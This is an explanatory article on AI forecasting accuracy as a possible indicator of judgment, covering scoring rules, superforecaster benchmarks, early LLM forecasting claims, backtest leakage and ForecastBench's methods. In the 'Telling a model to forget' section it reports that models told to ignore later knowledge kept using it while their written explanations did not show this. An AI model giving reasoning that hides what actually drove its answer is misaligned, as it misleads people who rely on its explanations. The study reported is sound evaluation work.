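# AI forecasting accuracy as a leading indicator of judgment

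## What forecasting accuracy measures and why it might signal judgment

Judgmental forecasting means giving a probability for a future event by weighing evidence, without a statistical model fitted to that kind of event. Intelligence analysts do it when they estimate the odds of a ceasefire. Since 2023, researchers have also tested general-purpose large language models at it. The tests matter partly because accurate forecasts are worth money, and partly because of a concern that AI may gain technical power faster than judgment. Judgment here means the ability to reach sound conclusions and choices when evidence is incomplete and no procedure gives the answer. The concern raises the question of whether there is an early measure of judgment.

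Forecasting accuracy is an obvious candidate for a leading indicator of judgment because forecasting is one part of judgment, psychologists have measured it in people for decades, and AI systems have lately become good at it. In September 2026 the Hindustan Times reported an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a benchmark of AI forecasters, that found no detectable difference in accuracy between AI systems and the best humans. Whether we can infer anything about wider judgment from such a result depends on what the scores measure.

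### How a forecasting question works

Where data are plentiful, statistical models usually predict better than human experts. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the studies that had compared experts with statistical formulas using the same information, and the formulas almost always did as well or better. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, explain why formulas are harder to apply to politics. A model of psychiatric outcomes can draw on thousands of patients, but an analyst predicting the spillover from the Syrian civil war has only that war and some earlier ones that loosely resemble it. The analyst has to decide, without a formula, which precedents count and how much the present case differs from them.

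People tend to report probability estimates in words, which leaves room for misunderstanding. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) retells a case from 1961. The US joint chiefs of staff thought the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had roughly a 30% chance of success, and told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy allegedly took this to mean a chance higher than 30%.

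A forecasting question specifies an event and a date, and forecasters answer with a number. Metaculus, an online platform where thousands of people post forecasts, prefers the form "Will X happen by date Y?" It gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question and suggests asking instead what score the country will get in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. The question's writer supplies resolution criteria, which define what counts as a Yes, and Metaculus asks that the title match them so that it doesn't mislead forecasters. Moderators review the draft before the question opens. Forecasters then enter a probability, which they can revise until the closing date. Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast at first so that the earliest forecasts don't influence later ones.

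An administrator then resolves the question by comparing the criteria with events. One question was whether US unemployment would stay above 5% through November 2021. The rate fell below 5% before then, so the question resolved No. Metaculus marks a question Ambiguous if nobody can establish the facts, and Annulled if the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed. Neither kind counts toward anyone's score. This is fair to the forecasters, but it removes from the record the cases in which a question no longer fits events, and noticing that is a good part of judgment.

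### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score. For a question with two outcomes it is

(f − o)²

where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

Take a forecast of 0.8. If the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it does not, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. Now suppose that the true chance really is 0.8. The forecaster gets 0.04 four times in five and 0.64 one time in five, which averages 0.16. No other forecast does better. A forecaster who says 0.7 expects 0.17, and so does one who says 0.9. In general, if the true chance is p, the expected score is

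(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term of the expected Brier score is the forecaster's own error, which is zero when the forecaster knows the event's true probability and reports it. The second term is a floor that depends only on the event. It is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.16 for an event with a probability of 0.8, and less than 0.05 at 0.95. A Brier score therefore means little by itself. A mediocre forecaster on easy questions will score lower (better) than a perfect forecaster on hard ones, so scores can be compared only when the questions are the same or matched for difficulty.

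The formula also shows why statisticians call the Brier score proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Some natural-looking rules lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that sets the score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. When predicting whether a die will land on six, a forecaster who gives the true chance of about 17% expects 0.72 points, while one who says 5%, knowing this is wrong, expects 0.80. A high score under this rule would therefore partly measure willingness to exaggerate.

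The "true chance" of an event depends on what a forecaster is able to know. Suppose 80 of 100 questions will resolve Yes. One forecaster cannot tell the questions apart and gives each a probability of 0.8. Another has studied them and gives 50 a probability of 0.96 and the other 50 a probability of 0.64. If 48 of her first group and 32 of her second resolve Yes, both forecasters' probabilities match the frequencies perfectly. Yet the first forecaster scores 0.16 and the second about 0.134, because her information reduced the lowest score she could expect.

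Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the events happen. In its account of a seminar by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the Long Now Foundation gives the example of a meteorologist, who is well calibrated if it rains on seven in ten of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Accuracy also depends on discrimination, also called resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not.

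A single average score can conceal whether a forecaster is good at calibration or at discrimination. A forecaster who says 0.6 for every event that goes on to happen and 0.4 for every event that does not will score 0.16, the same as the forecaster who said 0.8 a hundred times and could not tell one question from another. Yet she has perfectly separated the events that happen from those that do not, and anyone who noticed the pattern could change her forecasts to 1 and 0 and get a perfect score of zero. Poor calibration can often be corrected by a mechanical adjustment like this. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues describe the standard adjustment for crowds, called extremizing, which might change an average forecast of 0.7 to 0.9. No such adjustment can supply missing discrimination, so discrimination is closer to judgment than calibration is.

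The other common measure, the logarithmic score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Higher is better, and zero is perfect. A forecast of 0.8 scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it does not. The logarithmic score is also proper. The two rules compare as follows for an event with a true chance of 0.8.

| Forecast | Brier if it happens | Brier if it does not | Expected Brier (lower is better) | Expected logarithmic score (higher is better) |
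|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 | −0.53 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 | −0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.196 | −0.93 |

The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most at extreme probabilities. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains about 0.009 on the logarithmic score if right and loses 2.3 if wrong. The same move, if wrong, worsens the Brier score by less than 0.02. Metaculus prefers the logarithmic score for this sensitivity because it wants good forecasts of rare and consequential events, the ones below 10% or above 90%. Its Peer score is the average difference between one forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question. Its head-to-head score, which it uses to compare AI with people, makes the same comparison between two forecasters. Zero means they did equally well, and a negative score for a bot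 (an automated forecaster) means the humans did better.

### The human yardsticks

Because the floor depends on the questions, a test of AI needs people who answer the same ones, and the choice of people matters a great deal. Much of what researchers know about this comes from four yearly tournaments that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Five university groups competed to assign the most accurate probabilities to about 500 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won every year. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) credits training against cognitive bias, teamwork, grouping the best forecasters into elite teams, and the algorithms that combined individual forecasts.

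The weakest comparison group is the general public, meaning survey respondents with little or no forecasting experience, whose answers are usually summarised by their median. The next weakest is the Metaculus community, whose members forecast by choice and get feedback. Metaculus combines their latest forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. This median, called the Community Prediction, is more accurate than most of the individual forecasters because their separate errors partly cancel. When an AI won Metaculus' seasonal cup in September 2026, the Hindustan Times pointed out that the people who enter the site's open competitions are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

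Traders in a prediction market buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of $0.60 implies a 60% chance. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, collects the margins that Tetlock and his co-workers reported. Teams of ordinary forecasters beat the crowd's combined forecast by about 10%, markets beat those teams by about 20%, and teams of top forecasters beat the markets by 15% to 30%. These percentages appear to be reductions in the Brier score. The markets' place in this ranking is uncertain, because Mellers, McCoy and colleagues report that ordinary polls of forecasters, with the best aggregation, often did as well as the markets or better. The markets were also the project's own, not large exchanges.

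Individuals with proven records are a stronger benchmark than markets. Superforecasters are people whom researchers selected for their top records in earlier tournaments, originally the best 2% of the Good Judgment Project's volunteers in a given year. Metaculus similarly pays forecasters with strong records, called Pros, to serve as its human benchmark. The strongest benchmark is a team of such people or an aggregate of their forecasts.

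Among thousands of volunteer forecasters, some will reach the top 2% by chance, and their accuracy should fall the next year. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, tested whether this happened by placing the 60 best performers of the first year, called superforecasters, in five teams of twelve. As a group, their accuracy did not fall. The paper uses an older form of the Brier score that adds up the errors on both outcomes and so runs from 0 to 2. The scores given here are halved to fit a scale of 0 to 1, which is approximate because a few questions had more than two outcomes. Superforecasters averaged about 0.125 on forecasts made in a question's first week and 0.035 in its last, while untrained people working alone averaged 0.23 and 0.13. Superforecasters were therefore about as accurate in the first week of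 a question as untrained people working alone were in the last.

The superforecasters were both selected and given excellent colleagues, so the design mixes the effects of selection and teamwork. The authors think working together improved the superforecasters' accuracy. Individual records were less steady than the group's. According to Kokotajlo, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, which shows some regression toward the mean but far less than luck alone would produce.

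Superforecasters' lead is clearest on long-range forecasts. According to the Hindustan Times, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, as quoted by Kokotajlo, reports that superforecasters were more accurate at 300 days than regular forecasters were at 100. The figures differ because the first concerns the ability to distinguish between events and the second concerns overall accuracy. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters* (2021) reports an even larger gap, with members of the public on the company's open site making larger errors 30 days before the answer was known than superforecasters made at any point up to 300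 days before. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so its comparison deserves less weight than the tournament papers.

### Why accuracy might signal judgment

One reason to treat these scores as evidence of judgment is that events determine the right answers, whereas a test of reasoning usually relies on an answer key somebody wrote or a grader's opinion of an essay. An eloquent rationale doesn't improve the score of a bad forecast. This is useful for evaluating language models, which can produce a fluent case for almost any conclusion. Impressive credentials can also be a poor guide to accuracy. In Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, which ran from 1987 to 2003, many of the experts did worse than random chance, according to Kokotajlo, and all of them did worse than simple algorithms.

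A good test must also keep forecasters from answering from memory. A language model learns from a vast body of text, and the answers to an old test may be somewhere in it. The danger is acute in a backtest, which uses questions whose outcomes are already known and assumes that the forecaster has seen only earlier information. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, note that developers' stated cutoff dates for training data may be wrong, that later rounds of training can add newer facts, and that developers have a financial reason to exaggerate their results. Live questions avoid the problem because no text contains the outcome of an event that has not happened, but forecasters can still copy other people's predictions. Metaculus hides its crowd forecast for a period because someone who copied it would score decently without weighing any evidence.

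Superforecasters stayed accurate across IARPA questions on subjects as varied as pandemics, changes of leadership, negotiations and economic shifts. The traits that correlated with accuracy also resemble what people ordinarily call good judgment. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report that better forecasters looked for information that contradicted their beliefs, and that how often a person updated was the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy. However, these are correlations among human volunteers, and the same traits need not occur together in an AI system.

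Forecasting also differs from choosing. A decision-maker needs to know what would follow from each option, but only one option gets tried. In a Metaculus conditional pair, forecasters give the probability of an outcome if some event occurs and the probability if it does not. Once it is known whether the event occurred, Metaculus annuls the forecast for the other case. So even a perfect record leaves half of the comparison behind a decision untested, and it doesn't show whether the forecaster would have thought of the right options.

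Forecasting accuracy could still be a leading indicator of judgment, a measure that gives early notice of changes in it. It would have to track judgment, change before judgment does, and be possible to measure well.

Forecasting scores fail to track judgment if they can rise for reasons that have little to do with weighing evidence. The Good Judgment Project's data give grounds for concern. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues report that when researchers split the project's gains in accuracy into less bias, more information and less noise (random scatter in the forecasts), noise reduction accounted for over half of the improvement from training, teamwork and elite grouping. The gain in accuracy is real, but software can get some of it simply by asking a model the same question many times and averaging the answers. A score that rose this way might not come with any improvement in the model's other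 work.

Forecasting accuracy is a leading indicator only if it improves before the rest of judgment does. If the two improve together, accuracy indicates current judgment but gives no advance warning. Waiting for questions to resolve also shortens any lead, since a score on year-long questions describes a system as it was a year ago. Shorter questions give quicker results but don't test long-range forecasting. The Metaculus Cup looks about four months ahead, and many institutions need to plan over years.

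Small differences in forecasting accuracy are hard to measure because luck can easily hide them. The forecaster who says 0.8 when the true chance is 0.8 has an expected lead of 0.01 over the rival who says 0.7, but on any one question she is either 0.05 ahead or 0.15 behind. It takes about 256 independent questions for her expected lead to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. More are needed if some of the questions depend on the same election or war. When a test finds no difference between two forecasters, they may be equally good, or the test may have been too small to separate them.

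Similar scores may also mean that two forecasters are both close to the lowest achievable error, which leaves the better one no room to pull ahead. Weather forecasts become random about 15 days out because the atmosphere is chaotic, but nobody has established the equivalent limit for political and economic events. The Hindustan Times suggests that continued progress in AI may reveal how much of the rest of the future is unknowable.

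## The first claims of human-level forecasting, 2023 to 2024

Small samples and weak human baselines have been problems since the first tests of language models as forecasters. The systems in those tests ran on GPT-4 and its contemporaries and are now outdated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several newer systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the early results shaped what people believe about AI forecasting, and the errors behind the boldest claim could distort a test of any later model.

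### GPT-4 in a live tournament

Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in a Metaculus tournament that ran from July to October 2023 and attracted 843 people. They used the 23 of its 51 questions that had a Yes or No answer, such as whether the United Auto Workers would strike against a Detroit carmaker by mid-September and whether India would land a rover on the moon. GPT-4 got no news beyond the background text and resolution criteria from Metaculus. They prompted it to act as a superforecaster and consider base rates, and it forecast each question once. Because people can revise their forecasts for weeks, they compared each GPT-4 forecast with the crowd's median at the end of the day it was made.

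GPT-4's average Brier score was 0.20 and the crowd's was 0.07. The crowd came closer to the truth on 18 of the 23 questions, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.003). GPT-4 did not do significantly better than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. A difference at least that large would occur by luck 23% of the time.

Schoenegger and Park conclude that GPT-4 did not outperform the constant forecast, which is a slightly stronger claim than their data support. GPT-4 scored better than the constant forecast and was on the right side of 50% for 16 of the 23 questions. Its scores varied so widely that a lead of 0.05 would have to hold over about 52 questions to reach twice its standard error. The tournament was too small to distinguish a little skill from none, but it was large enough to show that GPT-4 was far behind the crowd. GPT-4 was not significantly more accurate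 on questions where the prompt included the crowd's median.

### Adding search and averaging

GPT-4 had no information about recent events, an obvious handicap in forecasting. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this with a scaffold, which is software that directs a language model's searches, repeated runs and final adjustment. The scaffold first has a model break the question into parts and write search queries for each. For an election, these might cover campaign finance and the economy as well as the polls. A cheaper model then rates the retrieved articles, discards the irrelevant ones and summarises the rest. The forecasting model receives the 15 most relevant summaries.

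The researchers then prompt the model to restate the question, argue for Yes and for No, weigh the arguments, and check its first estimate against historical base rates. Half of the forecasts come from a version of GPT-4 with extra training. To produce the training examples, the researchers ran the system on older questions and kept the reasoning that had led to better forecasts than the crowd's. They excluded forecasts more than 0.15 away from the crowd's, because training on lucky long shots would have made the model overconfident. The final answer is a trimmed mean of six forecasts, which limits the influence of outliers.

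The backtest used 914 questions from five forecasting platforms. All the questions opened after 1 June 2023, later than the stated end of the models' training data. The system forecast each question as of up to five past dates, using a news search restricted to articles from before each date. It scored 0.179 on average, against 0.149 for the crowd. The best model without news scored 0.208, and most of the 14 models tested scored close to 0.25 or worse.

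Halawi and colleagues also say in their abstract that the system surpassed the crowd "in some settings". They got this result by counting only forecasts made early in a question's life, with at least five relevant articles, and with the crowd's forecast between 30% and 70%, which left 22% of all forecasts. The system scored 0.240 on these and the crowd 0.247, so neither did much better than forecasting 50% every time would have. The last condition also removes the questions on which the crowd was confident, where it had its biggest advantage. The researchers chose the conditions using an earlier set of questions, so they did not simply pick the ones that gave the system a lead in the test results. But they call the lead significant at a little over 1.5 standard errors, short of the usual two, and they acknowledge that their standard errors are probably too small.

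Although the system did worse than the crowd, a weighted average of their forecasts scored 0.146, slightly better than the crowd alone.

### A crowd of models

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) tested averaging without the search system. They used 31 live yes-or-no questions from the next Metaculus tournament, which ran from October 2023 to January 2024 with 925 human participants. Within 48 hours of each question opening, they asked twelve models for three forecasts each and took the median.

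The models' median scored 0.20, significantly better than the 0.25 for a constant 50% forecast. The human median scored 0.19, but the two crowds were at parity only in the weak sense that there was no statistically significant difference between them (p = 0.85). To show that they were equivalent, the authors ran a test they had not planned in advance, with a margin of 0.081, which they admit is wide. That margin is larger than the human crowd's lead of about 0.06 over a constant 50% forecast, so a forecaster who said 50% to everything would also have fallen inside it.

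The models went from a large deficit against the human crowd in the summer tournament to a tie in the winter one, but not by getting a better score. GPT-4 scored 0.20 in the first and the twelve models scored 0.20 in the second, while the crowd's score worsened from 0.07 to 0.19. The questions were different, and the later ones may have been harder.

The human median was also a fairly weak benchmark. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared a crowd of models with a prediction market and found that the models fell well short. It attributes the different result to the earlier study's human baseline being close to a one-off poll of generalists. Market traders choose the questions they know about and keep responding to news and to each other.

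The study also did not show that a crowd of models beats its best member. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the crowd, though with 31 questions the difference could easily be luck. The models' forecasts were skewed towards Yes, averaging 57%, while only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened.

In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues showed the human crowd's forecast to GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 and invited them to revise their own forecasts. GPT-4 improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2 from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's first forecast with the crowd's gave 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2, both significantly better than the models' own revisions. Deciding how much weight to give other people's opinions is part of judgment, and here the models did it worse than a simple average.

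### The "superhuman" forecaster

The claims grew bolder over 2024. In August, *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (2024) reported human-level performance from a small ensemble of models with tools. On 8 September the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, announced a bot called FiveThirtyNine, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, described it as better than experienced human forecasters and about as good as crowds of them. Another posting of the announcement, *AI forecasting bots incoming*, justified the word "superhuman" by saying that crowds are mostly superhuman themselves. Dan Hendrycks, one of the authors, predicted that AI forecasters would soon automate most prediction markets, in a note reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AI prediction markets* (2024).

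The evidence was a backtest on 177 past questions, in which FiveThirtyNine had a Brier score of 0.0934 and the crowd had 0.0952. By a cruder measure, the bot's forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 87.7% of questions and the crowd's for 87.0%, a difference of about one question.

The bot's Brier score of 0.0934 was also calculated after Platt scaling, which uses a fitted formula to make a forecaster's probabilities more or less extreme. Before this step the score was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses. A finished product can reasonably include the step, since users get the adjusted probabilities. But the crowd's forecasts weren't recalibrated, and recalibration often improves crowd forecasts too, so the comparison can't show that the bot was better at weighing evidence.

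Danny Halawi, the first author of the study of search and averaging, then ran the bot's published code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. According to comments under *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. These questions were harder for the crowd as well, so the bot's two scores are comparable only relative to the crowd's. By that measure, the bot went from a lead of 0.002 to a deficit of 0.054. One question in the Metaculus data was about the speakership of the US House. Halawi also reported that GPT-4o could name the new Speaker, Mike Johnson, although he took office at the end of October 2023 and the bot's developers had assumed that the model's knowledge stopped that month.

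This was an informal check by somebody with a competing system, and it doesn't prove that leakage produced the original score. In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, nikos, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2024) accused this announcement and both February papers of misleading the public. They worked for FutureSearch, a forecasting company, and disclosed that a simple superhuman bot would make much of their work obsolete.

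| Test | Type | Questions | AI Brier score | Crowd Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoenegger and Park | Live | 23 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Halawi and colleagues | Backtest | 914 | 0.179 | 0.149 |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | Live | 31 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Phan and colleagues, recalibrated | Backtest | 177 | 0.0934 | 0.0952 |
| Halawi's rerun of the same bot | Backtest | 324 | 0.195 | 0.141 |

Later and larger tests supported the sceptics' view of this generation of models. The first version of the ForecastBench paper, *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), found that language models were significantly less accurate than the median superforecaster. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested newer models on 464 Metaculus questions. The models' scores appeared to beat the crowd's but were still significantly worse than the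 experts'.

### How the future gets into a backtest

In a backtest, information about the outcome can leak to a model through the documents it reads or through its training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls leakage through training "parametric leakage" and notes that cleaning the test data does not remove it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of both kinds.

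Misdated pages are the simplest case. A website may update an article without changing its date, or show current headlines beside an old article. The authors searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to pages dated between January and September of that year. They got a page dated 14 January that highlighted the prize. Phan and colleagues used a filter to discard articles that obviously contained later information. Such filters miss some pages. They can also make the system look more accurate than it is, because the original version of a discarded article might have pointed to the wrong answer and made the forecast worse.

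Correctly dated articles can leak information too, because search engines rank old pages partly by what has interested people since. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. A forecaster reading those results in a backtest would get a hint of what was coming. The researchers consider such examples strongly suggestive but not proof, since nobody can rerun the 2018 search engine.

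Leakage also occurs because stated cut-off dates are unreliable. Developers publish them only to warn users that answers may be out of date. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023 when President Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and it answered that it had no record of a meeting. When they told the model that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that this could have been a good guess, because newspapers in October were already discussing a visit.

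A single leaked outcome can overturn a close result. FiveThirtyNine's lead of 0.0018 per question adds up to 0.32 over 177 questions. If a leak moves one forecast from 0.4 to 1, the total score improves by 0.36, which is more than the lead.

The choice of questions can give away answers even if the model has seen nothing from the future. Suppose a researcher in 2025 backtests the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question can have resolved by 2025 only as No. By contrast, a question about whether something will happen by a distant date can resolve early only as Yes. Halawi and colleagues included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a set of questions that had all resolved by January 2024. According to Paleka and colleagues, at least 3.8% of that set resolved early in this way.

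That flaw was probably not decisive. If the system had answered 3.8% of the questions perfectly this way, its average would have improved by about 0.007, and it was 0.030 behind the crowd. But 0.007 was also its entire lead in the favourable setting. Questions that a model writes from old news reports are worse, because newspapers mostly cover things that happened. One such set included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Weak classifiers could answer over 80% of the Yes-or-No questions in that set correctly by exploiting shortcuts in them.

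### Telling a model to forget

If a model has already seen the outcomes, a researcher might tell it to use only what it knew before a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works, using nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. About 200 of the questions had resolved before the earliest model cut-off, and the rest after the latest. The researchers told the models to use no knowledge from after 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models should have been no better on the older questions than on the newer ones.

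The models did much better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores between the two sets. The remaining gap was 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for models trained to reason at length. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, where judgmental forecasting is most useful. The difference may be because heavily reported events have a stronger effect on models during training.

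Question difficulty probably doesn't explain the models' worse scores on the newer set, because those questions were only slightly harder for people. Metaculus forecasters scored 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one, while the models' average went from 0.11 to 0.24. Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions that were new to both, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. The comparison covers only one quarter, but the gap is hard to explain without leakage.

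Reading the models' reasoning does not reliably reveal the problem. An audit found that the gap remained even though over 98% of the written explanations made no explicit reference to later events. The reasoning models produced the cleanest explanations and had the largest gaps. An explanation can include a sensible base rate even when the final probability reflects the remembered outcome, so a persuasive rationale is poor evidence of how the model reached its forecast.

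### What a careful backtest can still show

Halawi and colleagues used questions from after the stated cut-offs, as did Phan and colleagues, so neither group relied on telling a model to forget. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that the flaws they found inflated the published results. But most leakage helps the model and not the crowd, whose members made their forecasts at the time, so a backtest is more believable when the model loses. The finding that a GPT-4 system with search scored 0.030 worse than the crowd is therefore more reliable than any of the claims that a model beat the crowd.

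Backtests are also useful for comparing versions of one system, as long as the versions are equally exposed to leakage. When Halawi and colleagues removed the extra training, the score worsened from 0.179 to 0.186, and when they also removed the news search, it worsened to 0.206. The gain from the extra training is fairly credible because both versions used the same kind of articles. The larger gain from search is less certain because search can also leak answers through misdated pages.

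Better design can reduce the leaks. Researchers can test a model only on events after its release, rather than after its stated cut-off, because its training data cannot include them. They can search a frozen archive of pages, and keep only questions for which either answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. Paleka and colleagues also recommend backtesting over several separate periods, because a system that bets heavily on one election can look skilled if it guesses right. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) uses a series of models from one family, with known training dates, to check whether each is more accurate on outcomes that could have been in its training data.

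These precautions leave few questions to test on. The newest models have the most recent knowledge, so the fewest past events are new to them, and a comparison of several models can use only events that are new to all of them. Researchers who wanted to compare the best current systems with people had to ask about events that had not happened yet and wait for the outcomes.

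## ForecastBench: language models against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute built ForecastBench to run live tests of this kind. Every two weeks it gives AI systems new questions, and it scores their answers as the outcomes become known. The institute says no other AI forecasting benchmark includes superforecasters. But the superforecasters took part only once, in July 2024, and the newest AI systems have never answered the same questions, so comparing the two groups depends on a statistical adjustment.

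### How the benchmark works

Every night, a program adds new questions to a question bank, records outcomes, and removes questions that have resolved or that a language model rates as low quality. When Karger and colleagues described the bank, it held 6,435 questions from nine sources. Every two weeks, the program draws a sample for the next round, originally 1,000 questions and later 500. AI teams get the sample 24 hours before their forecasts are due, too little time for people to answer that many questions by hand.

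Half of each round now consists of dataset questions, which the program generates by filling in a template from a public data series. The sources include ACLED, which records political violence and protest, and FRED, which holds economic statistics. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) gives examples from a recent round, including whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than its average over the previous year, and whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record in a month's time. Each dataset question can have up to eight forecast dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

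The other half are market questions, which the program takes from two prediction markets, Polymarket and Manifold, and two forecasting platforms, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The same round included questions about whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030 and whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September.

Dataset and market questions count equally towards the overall score, although far fewer market questions have resolved. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published code and data, reports that by August 2026 the superforecasters' score combined 521 results on dataset questions with 57 on market questions. Each market result therefore had about nine times the weight of a dataset result.

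ForecastBench has two main leaderboards. The baseline board ranks language models without extra training, search or other tools, so it shows how the models themselves are improving. The tournament board allows any method, and outside teams can enter. Tournament entrants get the market's forecast for each market question, and some have copied it. Claims of parity with superforecasters refer to the tournament board.

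A new system joins the leaderboard 50 days after its first forecasts, because the institute found that earlier rankings were too unstable. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, made its first forecasts on 31 August 2025 and was due to appear on 20 October. By day 50, only the dataset forecasts for 7 and 30 days ahead have come due, so a new system's rank initially depends on short-range forecasting. Rankings continue to change after that. Dominus, citing the institute's own analysis, reports that on market questions about 70% of the systems in the top quarter after 50 days stay there.

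A third, preliminary board shows results sooner, typically about ten days after a system's first forecasts. It covers only dataset questions.

### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

A Brier score depends on how hard the questions are, so the institute can't directly compare superforecasters' scores from 2024 with a new model's scores from 2026. It first estimates each question's difficulty. The adjusted score for one forecast, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets it out, is

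(f − o)² − d + D

where d is the difficulty of the question and D is the average difficulty of a reference set of questions. Subtracting d gives forecasters credit for doing well on hard questions. Adding D only moves the result back to the range of ordinary Brier scores, and it affects everyone equally.

For dataset questions, the institute estimates d with what statisticians call a two-way fixed effects model. The model treats each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question, plus luck, and estimates all the numbers together. It can do this because some forecasters answer questions from more than one period. Suppose that an older model answered both the 2024 questions and the 2026 ones:

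| Forecaster | Brier score on 2024 questions | Brier score on 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | none |
| Older model | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| New model | none | 0.08 |

The superforecasters come out 0.03 ahead of the new model when both are compared with the older model, which the superforecasters beat by 0.05 and the new model beat by 0.02. The new model's raw score on the 2026 questions is better than the superforecasters' score, 0.08 against 0.10, but the 2026 questions seem to have been easier, because the older model did 0.05 better on them than on the superforecasters' questions.

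A model's comparison with the superforecasters may run through several other models, each sharing questions with the next, and every step adds error. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4.5, then the best model, had no questions in common with the superforecasters, so its standing against them was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

The calculation also assumes that the older model forecasts equally well in both years, but a language model's knowledge goes out of date. If the older model did worse on the 2026 questions because it had missed two years of news, the questions would look harder than they were and the new model would get too much credit. To limit this bias, the institute excludes models from the estimate once they are more than a year past the end of their training data.

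Difficulty is simpler to measure for market questions on the tournament board, because the market has a forecast for every one. The institute uses the market's Brier score as the difficulty. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions and the markets scored 0.1003, so the superforecasters' result before rescaling is −0.0173. Adding the average difficulty in August 2026, 0.0769, gives an adjusted score of about 0.060.

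Dominus found that the market is easier to beat on some questions than on others, but this method assumes that it is equally hard to beat on all of them. When the market's error on a question rises by one unit, the average forecaster's error rises by only about two-thirds of a unit, so forecasters who happen to get questions with large market errors have an advantage. The superforecasters did not benefit from this, since correcting for their mix of questions would improve their market score by less than 0.001.

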